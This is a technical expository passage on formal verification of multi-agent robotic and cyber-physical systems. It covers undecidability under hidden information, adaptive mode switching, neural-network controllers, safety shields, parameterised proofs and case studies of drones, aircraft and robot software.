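Hidden information removes the advantage of taking turns, even if the players still move one at a time. The train and the gate controller could work backwards from their goals because each always knew the current state. A player that doesn't know what is in the queue has to choose the same move in every state that looks the same to it.

The problem is still decidable for a single agent playing against everyone else. The agent can track the set of states the game might be in, given what it has seen. A game with 20 states can have about a million such sets, and Alur and colleagues prove that exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case.

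No algorithm can always determine whether a team whose members see different things can enforce a goal. Alur and colleagues state this for turn-based games, relying on a proof by Mihalis Yannakakis, so taking turns doesn't make the problem decidable. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that designing distributed controllers is also undecidable in general, even if all the controllers move in lock-step.

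The usual proof uses two controllers that can't communicate. The environment tells each of them separately when to start printing the successive configurations of a Turing machine, one after another. The specification makes these demands:

- Each controller begins with the machine's starting configuration.
- If both start together, they print the same configurations.
- If one starts exactly one configuration ahead, whatever it prints must be what the machine would do next after the configuration the other is printing.
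- Each controller eventually prints a configuration in which the machine has halted.

Neither controller can observe when the other started, so each must print the machine's true run. Suitable controllers therefore exist only if the machine halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every machine. The difficulty comes entirely from what each controller can't observe, since the rounds are regular and the controllers need no randomness.

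Designers can make the problem decidable by restricting the agents' memory. If an agent's move depends only on its current local state, it has finitely many strategies, and a program could in principle try them all. But an agent with ten local states and three moves in each has 59,049 strategies, and a team of five such agents has about 7 × 10²³ combinations. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, point out that the number of strategies is a difficulty in addition to the state explosion.

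### The case for asynchronous agents

Some researchers prefer asynchronous models for these systems. If agents act only on their local states, swapping two consecutive independent steps by different agents makes no difference that either agent can observe. Each agent then makes the same choices, so partial-order reduction can preserve what a team is able to enforce, as long as the property being checked doesn't depend on the order of those steps or use "next". This argument fails if agents see the global state, because their choices could then depend on the order of the steps.

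Joint moves don't allow this reduction, since a lock-step round has no internal order to rearrange. Whether that matters depends on the agents. When ten robots each make one choice among three, lock-step already has fewer states than a single fixed order, so the reduction only removes extra work that asynchrony creates. But if each robot has three private steps to complete and may pause in any round, a lock-step model has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 states, one for each combination of progress. If only the final result matters, a reduced asynchronous model can run the robots one after another, which takes only 31 states.

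Asynchronous models can also leave the combinations implicit. *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems with Petri nets* (Adobbati and Mikulski, 2025) represents agents as Petri nets, diagrams in which each event is linked only to the agents that take part in it. The ten robots need 40 places, one for each local state, and 30 events. Adobbati and Mikulski find that such combined models are generally smaller than models that list global states, though a formula for a lock-step round can also be compact.

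Mikulski and colleagues reduce the work further by applying contracts to strategies. In one of their examples, two trains share a tunnel, and a signal shows which train may use it. The goal is a joint strategy that lets each train through infinitely often. A train that has left the tunnel can wait until the signal shows the other train's number before it requests entry again, so the two take turns. The method checks each train alone against a simplified model of the rest of the system, instead of searching all combinations of strategies. For teams of agents with unlimited memory, this replaces an undecidable problem with several that take exponential time. The method still depends on finding a suitable simplified model.

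With asynchronous agents, however, the details of communication can change which agents can enforce a property. Adobbati and Mikulski compare two models of a similar tunnel. In the first, a train and the controller carry out shared events together, and the controller alone can ensure that both trains get through. In the second, they only read each other's states, so a fast train can enter the tunnel repeatedly before the controller withdraws its permission. Guaranteeing that both trains get through then requires the trains to cooperate.

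## What can be proved when components adapt or learn?

The courier and its rival could choose any move, but the rules of their game never changed. An adaptive robot can lose a sensor, switch to a different control program or learn new behaviour while running. How much designers can prove about such a robot depends mainly on how much they know about these changes in advance.

### Switching between known modes

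In *Verifying the Adaptation Behavior of Embedded Systems*, Schneider, Schuele and Trapp describe a building that controls its lights automatically. A camera detects whether anyone is in a room. If the camera fails, the system uses motion detectors, which can miss a person who is sitting still, so the light control must also adapt by waiting longer before it switches the lights off. Schneider and colleagues report that in real systems a single sensor fault can set off a chain of adaptations that reaches more than 80 per cent of the services.

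*Using Abstraction in Modular Verification of Synchronous Adaptive Systems* (Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter, 2006) defines a type of model for synchronous adaptive systems in which each module has a fixed list of modes. Each mode has a condition for its use and its own rule for computing outputs. In every round, a module reads what the other modules sent in the previous round, selects the first mode on its list whose condition holds, and computes its outputs in that mode. Information that triggers adaptation travels separately from ordinary data, so a proof about mode switching can often leave out the calculations.

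The example has two modules and three sensors. Each sensor reading comes with a confidence level, a number that expresses how reliable it is. The first module normally uses sensor 1, which is accurate but easily disturbed. If confidence in sensor 1 stays low, the module falls back on the more robust sensor 2, and it returns to sensor 1 after three rounds of high confidence. The second module combines the first module's result with a reading from sensor 3 and passes on the lower of the two confidence levels. The actuator may break down if confidence is low for more than two rounds in a row, so the designers have to prove that this never happens.

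1. Confidence can be any integer, which gives the model infinitely many states. Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter replace the numbers with three labels: low (up to 50), medium (51 to 100) and high (above 100).
2. They assume that sensor 3 never has low confidence. The lower of the two levels is then low only if the first module's output is low, so the proof no longer needs the second module.
3. A model checker examines the first module by itself. Two low values in a row can get through, but if a third follows, the module is already using sensor 2, which they also assume is never low.

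If the module switched one round later, a third low value would reach the actuator. The proof also needs confidence in sensors 2 and 3 to stay above 50, because a value of exactly 50 counts as low.

### Adaptation that never settles

Modules that each adapt sensibly can keep each other switching forever. Suppose it is night, the room is empty, and the building's camera works only when the lamp is on. The detection module therefore uses the camera if the lamp was on in the previous round and the motion detectors otherwise. The light control switches the lamp off if the camera finds the room empty, but switches it on if only the motion detectors are working, in case someone is sitting still.

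| Round | Lamp | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | Camera |
| 2 | Off | Camera |
| 3 | Off | Motion detectors |
| 4 | On | Motion detectors |
| 5 | On | Camera |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, so the lamp flashes all night. A longer delay before each switch would only make it flash more slowly. The flashing would stop if the light control left the lamp off until the detectors registered movement.

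Adler, Schaefer and colleagues (2007), in *From Model-Based Design to Formal Verification of Adaptive Embedded Systems*, call a system stable if everything else eventually stops changing once the inputs do:

□(□ inputs steady ⇒ ◊□ modes and outputs steady)

General model checking methods check this formula slowly because they repeat one search inside another. Adler and colleagues instead delete every step in which an input changes or nothing changes. Any endless path that remains is an endless series of adaptations, so the system is stable if and only if no such path starts from a reachable state. The four states of the flashing lamp form a loop, so the lamp would fail the check.

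Adler and colleagues tried both methods on a building automation model with 108 variables and about 1.5 × 10²⁰ reachable states. The general method took 130 seconds, and theirs took less than one second. Separating adaptation from calculation also helped, since constructing the transition relation took about a second for mode switching alone and 92 seconds for properties that involved the calculations.

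### A car with 70 modes

In *Model-Based Development of an Adaptive Vehicle Stability Control System*, Adler, Schaefer and Schüle (2008) applied these methods to a system that helps a driver keep control of a car. One of its components determines how fast the car is turning, either by using a sensor that measures this directly or by estimating it from the steering angle, the front wheels, the rear wheels or the sideways acceleration. If the component can do neither, it switches off.

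The system has 28 components with 70 modes in total. These modes allow up to 6¹⁴ combinations, or about 78 billion, depending on how they are distributed among the components. The model has about 5 × 10¹⁸ reachable states because it also includes the quality labels that the components exchange. The researchers checked 151 properties on a computer with a 2.8 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory.

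| Property | Total time |
|---|---|
| A component that is off can always reach another mode | 84 s |
| Every component can always reach each of its modes | 63.8 s |
| Every component is always in one of its listed modes | 0.7 s |
| Every mode can remain active | 19.6 s |
| Adaptation settles if the inputs stop changing | 1,723 s |

The checks in the first four rows took less than three minutes in total, because the model checker could ignore the parts of the system that didn't affect each property. Stability involves the whole system, and the general method had not finished checking it after an hour. The number of states does not reliably predict how long a check takes. The building model had 30 times as many states as the car model, but its stability check took less than a second.

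The way engineers write the model also affects how long verification takes. Schüle's *Verification of Adaptive Embedded Systems* (2007) reports that, for what appears to be the same system, checking 151 properties took 782 seconds, or 298 seconds when the program used a different type of variable. In another experiment on the car, removing the parts of the model that couldn't affect the property being checked reduced the average number of variables from 232 to 38 and the average time for one group of safety properties from 263 seconds to 12. One of these properties was that the component limiting the steering angle never switches off while the steering sensor and motor are working.

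The checks revealed a design error. The mode that estimates the turning rate from the front wheels never stayed active for more than one round, because other components' reactions made the module switch to the steering angle. Adler and colleagues say that this might not be dangerous, but the designers had included a mode that the car could hardly use.

The proofs cover which modes the components choose, but not how the car moves. Switching repeatedly between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Engineers therefore still have to analyse the physical effects of switching, and may have to smooth the change from one controller's output to the other's.

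For larger systems, Adler, Schaefer and colleagues propose combining components into groups with only a few modes each (*Component-based modeling and verification of dynamic adaptation in safety-critical embedded systems*, 2010). If the rest of the system depends only on whether a group of ten modules is working fully, partly or not at all, designers can treat the group as one component with three modes.

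### Adaptation without common rounds

In the car model, all components adapt in common rounds. Göthel, Klös and Bartels's *Modular Design and Verification of Distributed Adaptive Real-Time Systems* also separates adaptation from function, but lets each component adapt at its own times. It uses Timed CSP, a language in which components run independently except when they meet by rendezvous. Each component has a functional part and an adaptation part, which regularly checks the functional part and changes its settings. The model includes how long these checks and changes take, whereas a synchronous model represents time only as a count of rounds.

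The proofs rely on refinement. Designers start with an abstract model that leaves most decisions open, then replace it with more detailed ones. A tool checks that every behaviour of the detailed model was already possible in the abstract one, so any property proved earlier still holds. Designers can add detail to the adaptation part and the functional part separately, and check one component at a time.

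Göthel and colleagues illustrate this with a daylight sensor and a dimmer. If the daylight changes and then stays the same for five time units, the sensor can tell the dimmer to adjust to a new target. They prove three properties:

- Two consecutive targets are different, unless someone adjusts the dimmer by hand in between.
- There are at least four time units between consecutive targets.
- The brightness changes by at most two levels between observations.

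None of these three properties holds in the most abstract model, which lets the dimmer choose any target. The second holds once the model details the adaptation parts, even if the dimmer's functional part is still abstract. The first and third also require a detailed model of the functional part. The proof of the third assumes at most one outside event, such as a button press, per time unit.

This example is much smaller than the car and doesn't include a check for endless adaptation, so it can't show which approach scales better. Timed CSP suits systems whose components don't run in common rounds and whose delays matter. If the components already run in common rounds, the synchronous model removes the need to consider when each one adapts.

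### A trained network in the control loop

Mode switching is manageable because the designers write every mode. In a neural network, however, a training program sets thousands or millions of numbers, called weights. If training ends before the robot starts work, the weights stay the same and the network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs.

In a synchronous design, the controller calls this function once per round. Let s be the state of the robot and its surroundings, N the network, and f the physical effect of the network's output during one round. The whole system then follows the equation

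sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, N(sₖ))

The state contains real numbers such as positions and speeds, so a tool can't examine the states one by one. Instead, it starts with the set of all possible starting states and computes a set that must contain every state the robot could be in after one round, but may also contain others. It then repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe for the number of rounds computed.

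Suppose a robot is between 8 and 12 metres from a stop line, and its network tells it to drive half the remaining distance in each round. A simple tool might keep one range for the distance and another for the movement:

| Round | Actual distance to the line | Computed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 to 12 m | 8 to 12 m |
| After 1 | 4 to 6 m | 2 to 8 m |
| After 2 | 2 to 3 m | −2 to 7 m |

In the first round, the robot moves between 4 and 6 metres. The tool subtracts the longest movement from the shortest distance, although a robot 8 metres away never moves 6 metres. The computed range widens by 50% each round, while the actual range halves. After two rounds, the tool can no longer rule out that the robot has crossed the line.

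Better tools record how the movement depends on the distance, and would compute the exact range here. They have more trouble with the nonlinear parts of a network. Many networks use neurons that output max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. If x could be positive or negative, the tool must either examine both cases or use a looser approximation that covers both. With 300 such neurons, there can be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The looser approximation makes the next set too large. More neurons then have inputs that could be positive or negative, so the errors grow faster.

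Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces these errors. However, if the state has six variables and the tool divides each variable's range into ten parts, it has to analyse a million pieces.

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, includes a category for neural networks in control loops. Up to 2024, most networks in this category had between about 50 and 500 neurons, and most tasks covered 10 to 50 rounds. Tools that analyse only one evaluation of a network can handle far larger networks, including image classifiers with millions of weights in another competition, VNN-COMP.

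Fifty rounds of 20 milliseconds last only one second. To prove safety for all later rounds, engineers need an inductive invariant, which here means a safe set of states that the robot can't leave. In the example, any distance from 0 to 12 metres leads to one from 0 to 6 metres, so the robot never crosses the line. The tool has to compute only one round to establish this, so errors don't accumulate over many rounds. But finding a suitable set is often difficult.

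The result also depends on an accurate model of the physical world. A robot could cross the line and return within a single round, so the analysis has to include the motion between rounds. If the network's input is a camera image, the model must also describe which images the robot could receive in each state, including images taken in rain or through a dirty lens.

### Learning during operation

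If a network continues to learn while the robot is working, its weights become part of the state. Even a small network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, a number with over 96,000 digits. The robot's experiences determine which settings it reaches, so a direct proof would have to show that no possible series of experiences could lead to unsafe ones.

Designers can make the problem easier by allowing updates only between rounds. Each round then uses one complete network, so other components never receive output from a half-updated one. The transition relation is well defined in every round, but the new network may still be unsafe.

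An update to several robots can cause failures if they don't all switch at the same time. Suppose the robots at the bridge learn a new rule that gives priority to robot 2 instead of robot 1. If only robot 2 has switched to the new rule and both are waiting, both enter and collide. If only robot 1 has switched, each waits for the other forever. If the robots share common rounds, they can agree in advance to switch together in round 500.

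A stronger remedy is to check each update before accepting it. The old network controls the robot while a copy learns. A verifier then checks whether the copy satisfies a contract. The robot adopts the copy if it passes and keeps the old network if the copy fails or the check takes too long.

Suppose the contract requires the network to preserve an invariant P, so that every state satisfying P leads to another state satisfying P. The robot's state satisfies P when it adopts a new network, and the new network also preserves P. By induction, P holds after any number of accepted updates. The verifier doesn't need to predict what the robot will learn, and it only has to analyse one round at a time. A check can safely take ten minutes, or 30,000 rounds of 20 milliseconds, because the old network remains in control during the check.

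The contracts for the bridge, which give robot 1 priority, also allow the robots to update in different rounds without colliding, as long as every new network keeps its robot's guarantee. However, the robots can't learn the rule that gives robot 2 priority, because it violates these contracts, even though it would be safe if both robots adopted it at the same time.

Checking updates guarantees only what the contract requires, not that the robot improves. The verifier may also reject good updates because its approximations are too loose. If the robot needs to learn within seconds, a ten-minute check may be too slow.

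### Overriding unsafe actions

Designers can avoid verifying the network by adding a simpler program, called a shield, that checks the network's proposed action in every round. The shield lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones.

It isn't enough to block actions that would cause an accident immediately. Suppose a robot must not cross a stop line. In each round, it can change its speed by at most one metre per round, and it then moves at the new speed. If its current speed is v, it still travels at least

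(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

metres before it stops. When the robot is 5 metres from the line and moving at speed 2, the network proposes speed 3. This would leave the robot 2 metres from the line, but it would need 3 metres to stop. It would cross the line two rounds later even if it braked as hard as possible. The shield therefore chooses speed 2 instead, which leaves the robot 3 metres from the line and needing only 1 metre to stop.

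For more complicated systems, designers can compute the safe states by working backwards, as in the game between the train and the gate controller, treating everything outside the robot's control as the opponent. They first remove the unsafe states, then repeatedly remove any state from which the opponent could force the robot into a removed state, until none are left to remove. From each remaining state, the robot has at least one action that keeps it among the remaining states whatever the opponent does. If the robot starts in one of these states and the shield permits only such actions, the robot stays safe in every later round.

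This guarantee covers any network, including one that has learned badly or that an attacker has replaced. A monitor with a backup controller provides a similar guarantee. When the robot is about to leave the region from which the backup can recover, the monitor switches control to the backup, which designers have verified in advance. Lui Sha, who later helped develop PALS, proposed this arrangement under the name Simplex.

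The shield or monitor must finish its check within the round, and it relies on correct sensor readings and an accurate model of the robot. If the floor is wet and the robot needs twice the distance to stop, the stop-line shield intervenes too late. A shield that enforces only safety doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches its destination.

Several robots may need to coordinate their shields. At the bridge, for example, the shields must include a priority rule, as the original controllers did.

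### Any number of robots

A system also changes when robots join or leave. The goal of parameterised verification is to prove a property for any number of components. Some systems have a cutoff, a number of components such that proving the property for every system up to that size also proves it for all larger ones.

In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for cutoffs in systems of identical agents. In each step of their model, either one agent acts alone or all agents perform the same action together. An agent's own state determines which actions it can take.

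For a simple safety property, checking a small number of robots is enough. Suppose two robots in a team of a hundred could collide. If we remove the other 98 from the run, the steps that those robots took alone disappear, but the remaining two still perform all the shared steps. They never needed the others to make a step possible, so they still collide. Therefore, if the robots in a team of two can't collide, no two robots in a larger team can either, and the cutoff is two.

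Removing robots can change which state comes next, so the argument doesn't work for formulas with "next". Kouvaros and Lomuscio explain that "next" can also be used to count agents, which makes the verification problem undecidable. For example, if n robots report once each, one per step, all have reported after exactly n steps.

The argument also fails if one robot can change the surroundings for the others. Suppose the gate to a bridge stays open only while a robot stands on a pressure plate beside it. With two robots, one has to stay on the plate, so they can never be on the bridge together. With three, one can stand on the plate while the other two enter and collide. If the gate needed ten robots on ten plates, the fault would first appear with twelve robots.

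*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) summarises how earlier results depend on which joint steps a model allows. In all three cases, robots can also act alone.

| Joint steps in the model | Does the earlier method always give an answer? |
|---|---|
| The surroundings with all robots, or with all robots of one type | Yes |
| The surroundings with one robot, or with two robots of different types | Only if it can establish a cutoff |
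| The surroundings with one robot, or with all robots | Only if it can establish a cutoff |

The pressure plate belongs in the second or third row because the gate responds to one robot. Lock-step execution would not move it to the first row, since the gate could still respond to a single robot's action within the round. Shared steps make verification easier only if they treat all robots, or all robots of one type, alike.

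Felli and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need a cutoff and works for both lock-step and interleaved models. It starts from a formula for the unsafe states, such as "two robots are in the restricted area", and works out which earlier states could lead there. The formulas don't include the total number of robots, so they cover teams of any size. The search may not end, but they prove that it does if the conditions in the model and the property have a restricted form.

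In one of their examples, an unknown number of robots attack a position that they can reach through either of two waypoints. The defender blocks one waypoint and fires at the other. If every shot destroys all the robots at a waypoint, the defence works against any number of attackers. If a shot is guaranteed to destroy at least one robot but not all of them, the defence works against a single attacker, but two who arrive together may get through, so a test with one attacker would be misleading.

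Parameterised models can also include robots that join or leave during a run. At the bridge, for example, a robot that hasn't joined yet can be "away". But a proof for any number of robots in lock-step assumes that the rounds still work with that many robots. If robots share a radio channel and each needs 0.1 milliseconds to send its message, a hundred robots take 10 milliseconds, which fits into a 20-millisecond round. A thousand robots take 100 milliseconds, so the designers would have to lengthen the rounds or let fewer robots send in each one.

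## What has been verified in robots, vehicles and drone teams?

Researchers who model how drones move continuously between rounds have verified only small teams, usually for less than a second of flight. Whether one drone hits another can depend on the millisecond at which its controller reads its position. Proofs that cover any number of robots can use a simpler model, in which a robot's position is one of a few values, such as "waiting" or "on the bridge".

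### An aircraft with controllers at different rates

To turn, an aircraft rolls to one side by moving flaps on its wings called ailerons. Rolling also swings the nose away from the turn, an effect called adverse yaw, which the rudder has to counter. *PALS-Based Analysis of an Airplane Multirate Control System in Real-Time Maude* (2013) describes a design in which separate controllers move the left aileron, the right aileron and the rudder, and a main controller coordinates the turn.

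The aileron controllers run every 15 milliseconds, the rudder controller every 20 and the main controller every 60. An extended version of PALS treats 60 milliseconds as one round, in which each aileron controller acts four times and the rudder controller three times. The aileron and rudder controllers receive a new target angle in their first step and keep it for the rest of the round. The main controller uses only the last angle each one reports.

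In the first design, the aircraft soon reached its new direction, but the yaw angle was unstable. The rudder could not keep up when the aircraft rolled too abruptly, and the controllers overcorrected small errors. The researchers therefore limited changes in the target roll angle to 1.5 degrees at a time. For errors below one degree, they also made corrections proportional to the square of the error, so an error of half a degree moves the rudder by 0.2 degrees instead of 0.4.

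They then tested a case in which the pilot orders a left turn of 30 degrees and, one second later, a heading 60 degrees to the right. Real-Time Maude found no yaw angle of one degree or more within 27 seconds, or 450 rounds of the main controller.

The search covered only a single run, because the pilot's commands were fixed and the controllers are deterministic. A simulation would have shown the same result. The model also allows the pilot to choose commands freely, but with three possible commands every 600 milliseconds, 27 seconds allow 3⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10²¹, different sequences of commands.

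The physical model assumes a constant speed of 50 metres per second, a constant altitude and no wind. It calculates the motion in steps of 60 milliseconds, as if the sensors took readings at exactly those times. On a real aircraft, the readings would come slightly early or late.

### Drones with imprecise clocks

PALS leaves out the exact time a controller acts within a round, which doesn't matter for most software. It matters for a moving drone, because a reading taken 10 milliseconds later gives a different position. In *Modeling and Formal Analysis of Virtually Synchronous Cyber-Physical Systems in AADL*, Jaehun Lee, Bae and colleagues therefore use Hybrid PALS, an extension that keeps the clocks in the synchronous model but still leaves out network delays and message buffers. Their tool, HybridSynchAADL, first appeared in 2021.

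Each drone in the model has a controller and a physical environment. The environment follows a differential equation, in the simplest case ẋ = v, where x is the position and v the velocity. Let p be the length of a round and c the time at which the drone's own clock starts round i, which is within ε of the correct time i·p. The drone then does two things:

- At c + tₛ, the controller reads the position.
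- At c + tₐ, the new velocity takes effect.

In a model of four drones, p is 100 milliseconds, ε is 10, tₛ is between 30 and 33, and tₐ is between 60 and 63. A drone can therefore read its position between 20 and 43 milliseconds after the nominal start of the round, and change its velocity between 50 and 73 milliseconds after it.

If the velocity changes from v to w after a milliseconds, the position at the end of the round is

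x + a·v + (p − a)·w

The drones' controllers command velocities of up to 2.5 in each direction, which we can read as units of distance per second. If a drone reverses from −2.5 to 2.5, the 23 milliseconds of timing uncertainty can change its final position by 5 × 0.023 = 0.115 units. The model counts two drones as colliding if they are less than 0.1 units apart both horizontally and vertically, so clock uncertainty alone can determine whether they collide.

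The tool can't try every value of a, because there are infinitely many. Instead, it treats a and the starting positions as unknowns in a formula. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for solutions to formulas about numbers, to check whether any values of these unknowns lead to a collision.

These formulas grow quickly because a controller may take different branches depending on its readings. After each round, the tool therefore merges all the branches into one formula with *or*. For three thermostats over two rounds, this cut the time from 4,055 to 0.6 seconds.

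### What the drone proofs cover

The four drones in the case study try to gather in one place. In the first safety check, the tool took 0.2 seconds to find a run that ended in a collision. In that run, the drones started with a velocity of about 365 in one direction, although their controllers never command more than 2.5. Lee and colleagues then limited the initial velocity to 1 in each direction, and the tool proved in 94 seconds that no drones collide within 500 milliseconds.

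The result about gathering is weaker. The tool found one run in which all the drones come within two units of each other, which shows that they can gather but not that they always do.

The drones also may not stay apart after 500 milliseconds. A drone stops if it is too close to the one drone whose position it receives. Drones 1 and 3 start only about half a unit apart in each direction, but neither receives the other's position, so the stopping rule doesn't keep them apart. The same is true of drones 2 and 4.

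Lee and colleagues also measured how far ahead the tool could prove safety within two hours, to a maximum of 1,000 milliseconds. They used simpler controllers for gathering and included a second task, flying in formation.

| Task | What the controller sets | 2 drones | 3 drones | 4 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Velocity | 800 ms in 33 s | 600 ms in 40 s | 500 ms in 25 s | 500 ms in 37 s |
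| Formation | Velocity | 900 ms in 156 s | 700 ms in 74 s | 800 ms in 1,623 s | 700 ms in 304 s |
| Gathering | Acceleration | 300 ms in 5 s | 300 ms in 8 s | 200 ms in 5 s | 200 ms in 7 s |
| Formation | Acceleration | 300 ms in 8 s | 200 ms in 5 s | 200 ms in 7 s | 200 ms in 10 s |

For five gathering drones, the tool took 37 seconds to cover 500 milliseconds of flight, but it couldn't cover 600 milliseconds, just one more round, within two hours. Setting the drones' acceleration is closer to how a real drone flies, but it makes the equations nonlinear, and the tool then covers only two or three rounds.

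A faster computer would therefore probably add few rounds. The time limit also seems to matter more than the number of drones, since the horizon was almost the same for five drones as for four.

### How much of this is due to synchrony?

Lee and colleagues compared the synchronous design of two drones in formation with an asynchronous version. To keep the asynchronous version simple, they gave it perfect clocks, no network delay and one fixed set of reading and acting times. It still had over 3.8 million states after one round and took more than 2.2 hours to explore, while the synchronous version took less than a second.

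As with the active-standby system, a tool that skips equivalent orders of events might have narrowed this gap. The result is still useful because it shows that adding physical motion doesn't remove the advantage of common rounds.

Synchrony only partly explains why the proofs finish. HyComp, another verifier for systems with continuous motion, analysed the same synchronous designs, but took 3,321 seconds to check four gathering drones over 500 milliseconds, about 135 times as long as HybridSynchAADL. Lee and colleagues translated the models for HyComp by hand and simplified them to make the comparison fair. HyComp did better in one case, proving three thermostats safe for 1,000 milliseconds, compared with 800 for HybridSynchAADL.

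The tool can also find errors caused by timing alone. Lee and colleagues made the reading and acting times less precise until the drones could come too close together. With four drones in formation, the symbolic search found a violation within three rounds in 23 seconds, while random simulation found none in 20 minutes. When they allowed a fourth round, random simulation found one in 14 seconds. The tool therefore runs both methods at once and reports the result from whichever finishes first.

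### Seven delivery drones

A newer version of the tool lets controllers run at different rates. POSTECH's *MR-HybridSynchAADL*, a project page last updated in May 2025, describes seven drones that deliver packets. Each has a slower controller for its mission and a faster one for flight, or the reverse, and different drones can use different periods. The researchers used three methods, which give very different guarantees:

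| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do all seven drones finish their deliveries in time? | Random simulation | Not always within 9 s, and no failure found for 12 s |
| Does a drone hover within 240 ms if another is nearby? | Symbolic search | Proved in about 50 minutes |
| Does an invariant of the control logic survive one 120 ms round? | Symbolic search | Proved in about 2 seconds |

The first result comes from a simulation that took 12 hours to simulate 12 seconds, and it is not a proof. The second is a proof, but only of a formula about a single drone hovering.

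The third result has no time limit, because an inductive invariant holds forever once it is true. The invariant includes the condition that a drone sends a halt signal only if another drone is close. The proof was also about 1,500 times faster than the one covering 240 milliseconds. But it doesn't show that the seven drones never collide, which would need an invariant about their positions and speeds.

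### Planning paths for 128 robots

The numbers are larger for robots that move between squares on a grid. *DRONA* (Desai, Saha and colleagues, 2017) presents a framework for teams of mobile robots whose clocks are nearly synchronised. The framework includes a planner that gives each robot a path through the grid, a language for programming the robots and a model checker for the programs.

A path specifies where a robot should be at each time, so clock skew can cause collisions even if the planned paths never conflict. As in PALS, two clocks can differ by up to twice the maximum error of either clock. A safe planner therefore has to leave at least that much time between one robot's departure from a square and another's arrival, plus the time the robots need to move in and out.

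DRONA's developers tested the framework on a system of robots that deliver mail by priority. According to the project page, model checking a simplified version of the system took a few minutes to find bugs that several hours of random simulation had missed. The planner worked for up to 128 robots and grids of 256 by 256 squares.

The planner can compute paths quickly for 128 robots, but this doesn't mean that a model checker has explored the complete behaviour of a team that size. The proof can cover a large team because it concerns the rule for reserving squares, which is the same for every pair of robots. The reservations protect the robots only if they follow their paths closely enough. A gust of wind that pushes a drone into the next square can cause a collision even though the plan is correct.

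### Robots that look, compute and move

Theorists study much simpler robots to find out which tasks depend on synchrony. Each robot is a point that has no memory and sends no messages. It repeatedly looks at where the others are, computes a destination and moves there. The robots all follow the same rule but have no common compass, so they may disagree about which way is north.

| Version | When the robots act |
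|---|---|
| Fully synchronous | All robots look, compute and move together in every round |
| Semi-synchronous | In each round, some of the robots act together and the others stand still |
| Asynchronous | Each robot takes its steps at its own pace, so it may move long after it looked |

In the last two versions, we assume only that no robot permanently stops acting. Turn-taking, where one robot acts per round, is a special case of the semi-synchronous version.

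Suppose two robots have to meet at exactly the same point. In the fully synchronous model, each can move to the midpoint between them, and they meet after one round. Ichiro Suzuki and Masafumi Yamashita proved that in the semi-synchronous model, no deterministic rule guarantees that they ever meet.

To see why, let the robots' compasses point in opposite directions. If robot A sees robot B three metres to its north, then B also sees A three metres to what it considers north. Both robots therefore always compute the same move from their own point of view. In each round, we can keep them apart as follows:

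1. If the rule tells a robot to go to the other's position, let both robots act. They swap places.
2. If the rule tells a robot to go anywhere else, let only one of them act. It arrives at a point where the other robot isn't.

If we alternate between the robots in the second case, both keep acting forever and never meet. The asynchronous version also allows all these runs, so the task is impossible there too.

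This matters less for physical robots. If the robots go to the midpoint one at a time, each move halves the distance between them, so robots that start a metre apart are less than a centimetre apart after seven moves, which is probably close enough. The theorem still shows that an algorithm proved correct in lock-step can lose its guarantee when a single robot skips a round.

Asynchronous algorithms are hard to check by hand because a robot can move based on an outdated view, as at the bridge. Béatrice Bérard, Pascal Lafourcade and colleagues model-checked two published asynchronous algorithms for robots that explore a ring of places. One requires the robots to keep visiting every place without ever sharing one, and the team found a run that violates its specification. They repaired the algorithm. Model checking can only cover particular ring and team sizes, so they used induction to prove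 the new version correct for the rest.

### Making robot software repeatable

Most robot software doesn't run in rounds. In ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework, programs called nodes send each other messages and react to each message when it arrives. AUTOSAR Adaptive, a standard platform for the more powerful computers in cars, also doesn't fix the order in which programs handle each other's messages. Two test drives with the same sensor readings can therefore produce different decisions.

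Even programs that run at regular intervals can lose data this way. Suppose a camera program stores a new image every 50 milliseconds, and an obstacle detector reads the latest image at the same interval. If the camera's clock is fast by one part in 10,000, the two programs drift apart by 5 microseconds per image. After 10,000 images, or a little over eight minutes, the camera has stored one more image than the detector has read, so one is lost.

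Small variations in timing make this worse. If an image could be stored before or after the detector reads whenever the two events are less than a millisecond apart, then for a period of about 20 seconds the detector may repeatedly skip images or read them twice. A five-minute test might not include this period.

In 2020, Christian Menard and colleagues studied this problem in a demonstration brake assistant from the AUTOSAR consortium. They found that the original program was nondeterministic and lost enough messages to threaten safety. They rebuilt it with reactors, the components that Lingua Franca uses, so that each program handled messages in tag order.

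Soroush Bateni and colleagues did similar work on Autoware.Auto, an open-source program for self-driving cars based on ROS 2. They showed that its messages could arrive in arbitrary orders, and moved it to a framework that fixes the order. They considered the added delay manageable.

The acceptable delay depends on the number of machines and the speed of the car. Suppose an image passes through programs on four machines, and each has to wait up to 12 milliseconds to be sure no earlier message is still on its way. The waits can add up to 48 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels almost a metre. The designers have to weigh this distance against the risk of losing an image, which would delay braking by 50 milliseconds.

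### A locked door in the model

Fixing the order of messages doesn't guarantee the order of the physical events they trigger. Sirjani, Khamespanah and Lee illustrate this in *Model Checking Software in Cyberphysical Systems* with a train whose door must be locked while the train is moving. When the driver presses a button, a controller written in Lingua Franca sends two messages with the same logical time, one telling the door to lock and the other telling the train to move.

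At the end of each logical instant, either the door in the synchronous model is locked and the train is moving, or the door is unlocked and the train has stopped. The model therefore satisfies the safety property that the train never moves with its door unlocked. On the real train, though, the door and the motor may have separate computers. If the message to the motor arrives first, or the bolt takes half a second to close, the train starts moving with its door unlocked.

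Stopping is even more dangerous because the same program sends the door's unlock command and the train's stop command at the same moment, and a train takes much longer to stop than a door takes to unlock.

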